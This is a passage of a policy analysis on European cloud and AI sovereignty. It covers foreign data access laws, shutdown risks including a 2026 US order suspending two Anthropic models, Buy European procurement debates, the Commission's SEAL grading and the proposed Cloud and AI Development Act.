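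Caffarra and EuroStack would rely on European ownership to keep cloud services out of US authorities' reach, but the CLOUD Act can also apply to European companies that do business in the United States.

Legal scholars at the University of Cologne wrote an opinion on US access to data for Germany's interior ministry, and it became public only after a freedom of information request. According to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, the scholars concluded that US authorities have far-reaching access to data, including data stored in the EU. The opinion covers what US law permits, so it doesn't show that US officials often use this power.

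European-owned providers can also face foreign demands for data. In April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police demanded subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses on OVHcloud's servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* reports that the police directed the order at the French company's Canadian subsidiary and did not go through the legal assistance treaty. A judge in Ottawa then ordered the subsidiary and OVHcloud in France to comply.

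*What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025), by a Canadian lawyer, objects that the judge ordered a French company to break a French law meant to protect France's data sovereignty. heise online's *Canadian Court* says the ruling also alarmed the French government. The police wanted account information and metadata, not the contents of files, but OVHcloud faced the same conflict Microsoft would face over a US warrant.

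The power isn't unusual. The Canadian law firm Osler notes that the United Kingdom has a law for obtaining electronic data stored abroad, and that under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation a court in one member state can order a cloud provider in another to produce data wherever it is stored.

The case is awkward for the campaign because OVHcloud was among the first signatories of EuroStack's open letter. The judge looked past the local subsidiary to the group that held the data, which partly confirms the campaign's reasoning. But the case also shows that a company's foreign business matters as much as its nationality. A European provider can reduce its exposure by staying out of the American market or by keeping its US operations away from European customers' data, while Microsoft remains exposed because it is a US company. European ownership therefore makes protection possible, but a buyer would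 still have to check whether the provider has arranged its business to provide it.

### The promise to fight a shutdown

A demand for data usually leaves the service running. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, addressed the separate fear of a shutdown in an April 2025 post quoted by Fortune. He wrote that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, the company would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available". Microsoft's *One year on* (2026) says this commitment is now legally binding in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

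Caffarra's doubt that hyperscalers would sue seems a weak objection here, because Microsoft has fought the US government in court before and has strong commercial reasons to do so again.

Microsoft's promise would achieve little. The company has not undertaken to win in court, or to disobey the order if it loses. Unless a judge quickly paused the order, customers could lose the service while the case went on. The promise also refers to "cloud operations in Europe", which does not obviously cover a sanction against one person or institution.

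De Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that a shutdown was extremely unlikely and would be suicidal for Microsoft, given its investments in Europe. This is persuasive evidence that Microsoft does not want a shutdown, but little evidence of what the US government might order it to do.

Technical measures offer more protection than a lawsuit. AWS keeps a copy of its source code in Europe so that staff there can maintain the sovereign cloud if the region is cut off from the rest of the world. It also promises twelve months' notice before ending any of that cloud's services, though a government order might not allow that long. Google says that if it had to interrupt its ordinary cloud, it would give its code to customers who had the engineers to run it. Microsoft has arranged for European partners to help keep services going. Forrester's *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious Tech Execs In Europe*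 observes that moving Microsoft's applications to a European company's cloud doesn't make customers less dependent on those applications.

S3NS and Bleu could keep operating for a while if Google or Microsoft stopped supplying them. Thales has publicly committed to maintaining S3NS for twelve months if there is a problem with updates. Security becomes a problem after that, if not sooner. Limantour said the risks of missing updates would take half-years, not days, to become serious. Chatelain cited ANSSI's estimate that attackers take five days on average to exploit a flaw, and said other experts had told her 24 hours. Both could be right, since a system may run safely for months until somebody finds a serious flaw that only the American supplier can easily fix.

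### The International Criminal Court

The best-known example of a cut-off concerns one person's email account, far short of a continental shutdown. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

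Smith denied that Microsoft had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. But Techzine notes that Microsoft's own account includes the "disconnecting" of Khan's mailbox, during which the company stayed in contact with the court. Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence on the matter, Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports. The company maintains that the court decided who had access.

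The two versions conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the court kept its services while its chief prosecutor lost his account. Whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision is still disputed, but US sanctions were the reason either way.

The US sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, on 20 August 2025 because he had authorised arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, a summary of the French deputies' final report, says he suddenly found his accounts blocked and his bookings cancelled, and could no longer pay by card. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use.

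A European-owned provider would probably have helped with email, as Khan's move to Proton suggests. The court has begun moving to OpenDesk, a German open-source office suite. But a European provider could not have restored Guillou's bank cards, and one with a large American business might hesitate to serve a person under US sanctions. The French report therefore recommends activating the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws. Without such legal backing, a European owner may give in to the same pressure.

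### Washington's order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government cut off an AI service far more widely. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The department used export controls and cited national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States".

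Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the US order. The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company's other models stayed available, according to Business Today's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (2026).

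The company and the government then held talks. Fortune (2026) reported that by 26 June the department had agreed to let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it said a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

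Latombe concluded that the kill switch was no longer just a hypothesis, and for AI models he is right. A single letter was enough to cut off users around the world from a commercial service for 18 days. A promise to sue, like Microsoft's, would have shortened the interruption very little unless a court had acted within days. But the order did not affect cloud services, so a hospital that kept its records with AWS could still open them.

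Moving those records to a European-owned cloud would not have kept access to Fable 5, because the restriction applied to the model and the nationality of its users. A hospital that already had an alternative, such as an open-weight model or one from the French company Mistral, could have kept working whether its cloud provider was European or American.

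## Whether Europe should reserve contracts for European-owned suppliers

A government that reserves contracts for European-owned cloud companies gives up any better or cheaper offer from Microsoft, Google or AWS. It may also have to defend the decision under World Trade Organization rules. Caffarra thinks a European industry is worth both drawbacks. Her opponents, several of whom speak for American companies, disagree.

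### What a "Buy European" rule would cost

The most alarming figures come from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that favours free trade. In *EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, Bauer puts the gap between EU and US investment in cloud and related technology at $1.36 trillion. He estimates that closing it would take $157 billion of investment in 2030, rising to $1.2 trillion a year by 2050, or up to 6.4% of the EU's GDP. He also cites ECIPE research which found that broad limits on buying foreign technology could reduce EU output by €610 billion a year.

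Neither figure fits what Caffarra asks for. The first is based on Europe trying to match the United States, but she wants "a bigger share of our own market" and expects Europeans to keep working with US suppliers. The second is ten times Synergy's figure for the European cloud market's revenue in 2024. Customers can gain far more from a service than they pay for it, but a loss that large would require restrictions well beyond government offices. Bauer's estimate comes from work on a proposed EU security certificate for cloud services, which he treats as largely equivalent to EuroStack's demands. Even the proposals in EuroStack's procurement paper, which sets no ceiling, would bind only public buyers.

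Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the main lobby for American business, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) warn more vaguely of higher prices for governments and slower innovation. They say these effects "are not hypothetical" but give no prices. Caffarra gives none either when she calls US suppliers "extractive and extortionate". European providers deny that they cost more on a like-for-like basis, according to *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI. The dispute over prices therefore remains open, but a public body that switches suppliers will have to pay for the switch.

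Bauer accuses EuroStack's backers of hypocrisy because several run their own services on Azure, AWS or Google Cloud, while others take payments through PayPal or hold meetings on Zoom. His list also includes MySQL and WordPress, but these are open source, so a European company can run and change them without American permission. Much of the rest of the list supports Caffarra's complaint that Europeans have become dependent on US services. But it is awkward for the companies concerned, because a supplier that runs on AWS could struggle to pass the test that EuroStack wants governments to apply.

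### Trade rules and retaliation

The EU and the United States both belong to the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members open many of their public contracts to one another's companies. In mid-2025, EU officials were wondering how to fit a European preference within the agreement, according to *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

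Caffarra answers that the United States has favoured its own suppliers since the Buy American Act of 1933. She leaves out that the US government has long waived that preference for suppliers from other members of the procurement agreement, on contracts the agreement covers. RUSI suggests a closer parallel is FedRAMP, the scheme that controls which cloud services US federal agencies can use, although FedRAMP is mainly a security review.

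She also points to Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets member states protect their essential security interests. That article is an exception to EU rules and doesn't by itself excuse a breach of a WTO agreement. The procurement agreement has its own exceptions, and the European Commission relies on one that allows measures necessary to protect "public morals, order or safety".

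That exception suits EuroStack's legal argument better than Caffarra's economic one. A government can plausibly say that it must keep police files away from foreign authorities to protect public order. That argument would be harder to make for a rule meant to keep profits and research in Europe, which Caffarra calls her main motive. EuroStack's *More Sovereignty Measurements…Towards a Meta-Framework?*, a blog post written mainly by Mark Neufurth of IONOS and Stéfane Fermigier of Abilian, denies that the jurisdiction gate is protectionism. But it also describes EuroStack's criteria as "an industrial policy tool", which opposing lawyers would surely cite as evidence against that denial.

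Caffarra finally replies that the EU breaks WTO rules more often than it admits. She quotes Beth Baltzan, a former adviser to the US trade representative, who cites research finding that the EU complied with fewer than 40% of the rulings against it. Baltzan adds that a country can keep an unlawful measure if it accepts retaliation from the side that won the case. This argument may be good politics, but anyone who makes it concedes the critics' point that a "Buy European" rule could provoke retaliation.

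The Trump administration might retaliate without waiting for a ruling, and Europe would be most vulnerable in the years before its own suppliers had grown. Blancato (2026) says in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, that the Commission left an explicit "Buy European" mandate out of its June proposals to avoid US retaliation. The Commission had already tried another approach in its own purchasing.

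### How the Commission grades a cloud

The Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which the European Commission introduced in October 2025, measures how much control outsiders have over a service. It has eight objectives: strategy, law, data and AI, operations, supply chain, technology, security and environmental sustainability. For each one, the buyer gives the service a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* defines five levels.

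| Grade | Name | Control from outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | No sovereignty | Exclusive, under non-EU law |
| SEAL-1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | Exclusive, although EU law formally applies |
| SEAL-2 | Data sovereignty | Indirect, with important dependencies |
| SEAL-3 | Technological sovereignty | Marginal |
| SEAL-4 | Full digital sovereignty | None, and no critical foreign dependencies |

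A service's overall grade is its lowest grade on any objective, so excellent encryption cannot make up for a bad grade on law. The buyer sets a minimum grade, rejects bids below it, and ranks the rest by a weighted sovereignty score. Fermigier (2025), in *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal*, notes that strategy and law, the objectives that cover ownership and foreign legal reach, together make up 25% of that score.

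Suppose a foreign-owned provider and a European one both meet the minimum. The foreign-owned provider earns 40% of the points for strategy and law and 90% of the rest, for an overall sovereignty score of 77.5%. The European provider earns all the points for strategy and law but only 65% of the rest, so it scores lower, at 73.75%.

EuroStack fears this result when it says the framework "enables sovereignty-washing by design". But the minimum grade matters more than the score. SEAL-3 requires complete insulation from non-EU law, which a company with a US parent could hardly promise, so a buyer who sets the minimum at SEAL-3 has something close to EuroStack's gate. Neufurth and Fermigier ask for a minimum of SEAL-3 or SEAL-4 where essential security interests are at stake, and say the Commission could keep its scoring.

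SEAL-4 would be an odd choice for now. The Commission admits that nobody can realistically reach it while Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware.

The Commission avoids a confrontation with the hyperscalers by grading bids. EuroStack says they threaten to challenge any exclusion as illegal discrimination, and it blames such threats for the failure of Gaia-X. Buyers can also learn more from a grade than from a pass or fail on ownership, because the grade shows which dependencies remain.

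### The April 2026 tender and the case of S3NS

The Commission set the minimum at SEAL-2 for its €180 million tender and chose four winners in April 2026. According to EuroStack, three reached SEAL-3: STACKIT, Scaleway, and a group led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom with OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a group led by Proximus with S3NS, Clarence and the AI company Mistral, reached SEAL-2.

Neufurth and Fermigier write that many people were troubled that a service running Google's technology could qualify at all. S3NS is a hard case because its European operator relies on non-European technology. The Commission's guidance describes almost exactly this situation at SEAL-2, where the service continues after a break with the supplier but loses updates and patches.

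So the grade seems fair. "Sovereignty-washing" is a poor description of S3NS, because Google doesn't hold the data and can't switch the service off. EuroStack has a better argument about what such a service should be used for. A ministry could reasonably use S3NS for a public website but refuse it for a system that must keep running safely through a long dispute with Washington.

The higher grades also call for caution. OVHcloud belongs to a group graded SEAL-3, although a Canadian judge had ordered it to hand over customer account data held in Europe. Post Telecom's group may have separated its service from OVHcloud's foreign business well enough to satisfy the Commission. But according to the guidance, bidders largely assessed themselves, which left officials with a lot to check. The guidance's 43 questions cover subcontractors and suppliers as well as the bidder, so a company has many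 opportunities to describe itself favourably.

### Whether European companies have enough to sell

The tender shows that European companies can supply basic computing, storage and development tools to a demanding public customer. It is much weaker evidence that they could do so for everyone. The tender is worth €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year shared among four winners. Rikap and Stan (2026), in *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?*, count 3,609 agreements between EU member states and Microsoft, Amazon or Google for cloud or AI, worth €10.8 billion, or 60 times the value of the tender.

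"When you want to buy European, you need to have something to buy," Dariusz Standerski of Poland's digital ministry told the Financial Times. Bert Hubert, whose objection led him to leave EuroStack, was harsher because he blamed unwilling customers as well as unwilling suppliers.

Caffarra can answer only part of this objection. Reserved contracts should get suppliers building if they are holding back because they have no orders. But if they would rather not build, the contracts will pay them for what they already sell, and the public will get a worse service for its money. RUSI also warns that companies protected from global competition may never become competitive. Governments could reduce that risk by making European suppliers compete with one another and paying only for services that work. The tender is too recent to show whether the winners will expand.

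Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands are among the governments that have already left some foreign digital providers, according to RUSI. RUSI also notes that France's domestic intelligence agency extended its partnership with the US company Palantir in December 2025, while the French government was promoting European alternatives. These decisions show that switching is possible and that even its advocates make exceptions, but they don't show that it saves money.

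Reserving contracts for European suppliers is harder for AI because it needs much more computing. Blancato puts the EU's data-centre capacity at 12 gigawatts and the expected need at 32 to 60 gigawatts. The 12 gigawatts include American-owned centres, so European companies offer less than that. The Commission says the shortage already forces European businesses to send important work through the hyperscalers. Mistral's place in the Proximus group gives public buyers a European developer of AI models, but a ministry that wants the most capable models will still look to American suppliers. RUSI expects critics to argue that denying those systems to Europe's armed forces would weaken the security the rules are supposed to protect. Supporters of the rules can reply that a less capable system may be better than one a foreign government can withdraw.

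Estimates of the cost of filling the gap vary widely. The Irish Times gives EuroStack's figure as €300 billion over a decade and reports other estimates of up to €5 trillion, without saying who made them. The highest figure is nearly 17 times EuroStack's, so the two probably don't cover the same project.

### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would require

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would extend graded requirements to public buyers throughout the EU. In the preamble, the Commission accepts much of Caffarra's diagnosis, writing that the tailored clouds now on sale do not solve the problems of foreign legal reach and possible disruption. It proposes four "Union assurance levels", on a different scale from SEAL.

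| Level | Main requirement | Who checks | Could a US-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in the EU | The provider itself | Yes |
| 2 | Safeguards against foreign control | Independent auditor | Blancato thinks a US company could take part through a cloud with a European majority owner |
| 3 | No foreign control; rules on EU staff | Independent auditor | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
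| 4 | Full European development and control | Independent auditor | No, on Blancato's reading |

Every public body would have to buy at least level 1. Each member state would also identify the activities that matter to public order, including defence, policing and justice, and decide whether they need level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate. A buyer could depart from the rules if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. That last exemption addresses some of the warnings about price, but a reluctant IT department could also use it to avoid the rules.

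The Commission says most public services would not need the highest levels, and Blancato expects only 1% of public-sector data to fall under level 4. US companies could therefore keep a large part of the market. CADA also sets a target for member states to award 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized firms, which is closer to Caffarra's reserved share. But this is only a target, and OVHcloud and IONOS are too big to benefit. For innovative services, buyers would also give bidders points for contributing to Europe's technology industry. The Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120 and says these points must not decide the contract.

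CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include many Big Tech groups, still calls the proposal discriminatory. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), it describes levels 3 and 4 as "closed-market requirements dressed up as policy thresholds". It also fears 27 different national regimes and a later extension of the rules to private banks and energy companies. CADA would let such companies assess their own risks voluntarily, but the Commission could make assessments and protective measures compulsory.

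To recognise a foreign country under the level 3 exception, the Commission would have to find that the country's safeguards leave no risk of disruption or of unauthorised access to EU data. CCIA says that no major technology-producing country meets this standard, and that the EU doesn't either. The complaint has some merit, because the EU's own e-Evidence Regulation lets courts demand data stored abroad. The United States would have particular difficulty because of the CLOUD Act and section 702 of FISA.

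Rikap and Stan read the same proposal in nearly the opposite way, arguing that even level 4 leaves room for Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their reason is that the criterion is control, and a subsidiary could be run separately in Europe while a foreign company owned part of it. This may well be true of a minority stake like Google's 5% of S3NS. The argument is less convincing for a subsidiary that Amazon owns outright, since an owner that can replace the managers normally has control. The special procedure at level 3 would also make little sense if ordinary US subsidiaries could already qualify.

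### The alleged loophole and the next steps

CISPE, a trade association for cloud infrastructure providers, welcomes level 3 but thinks a US company could get around it through a reseller. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) describes a European "aggregator" that signs the contract, passes the ownership test and then resells services from a foreign-controlled subcontractor. CISPE says the package could be recognised at level 2, 3 or even 4, as long as the subcontractor has no direct access to sensitive data.

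Keeping the subcontractor away from the data would help against a warrant, but would do little against a cut-off if the service could not run without the subcontractor. If CISPE has read the annex correctly, CADA would be weaker on subcontractors than the Commission's own tender, which involved examining the whole chain of subcontractors and suppliers.

CISPE also wants the Commission to stop calling levels 1 and 2 sovereign, because almost any vendor could meet them. This change is easy and sensible. Without it, a US company could advertise an official sovereignty level just for keeping its data in Europe, and the EU would be helping with the marketing that EuroStack complains about. CISPE's other request is equally modest. Public buyers would have to check whether a European service exists, but they could still choose something else.

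Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on the text before it becomes law. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the European Parliament wanted greater control over essential technologies and more help for European industry. A week later, Parliament's research service still listed the law as in progress. The Council does not appear to have published a common position by early December. Blancato says France favours a European preference while Germany wants a more inclusive approach.

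Connect Europe (2026), the telecoms operators' trade association, supports the proposal but wants "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements. Some operators have interests on both sides, since Orange co-owns Bleu and Proximus led the bid with S3NS.

In July, Caffarra called the June proposals disappointing, but she does not appear to have published a detailed response to the four levels. Her impatience is understandable, because some ministries could keep their present suppliers for two years after CADA takes effect. Member states would have a year to assess their risks and up to another 12 months to move services that fall short.
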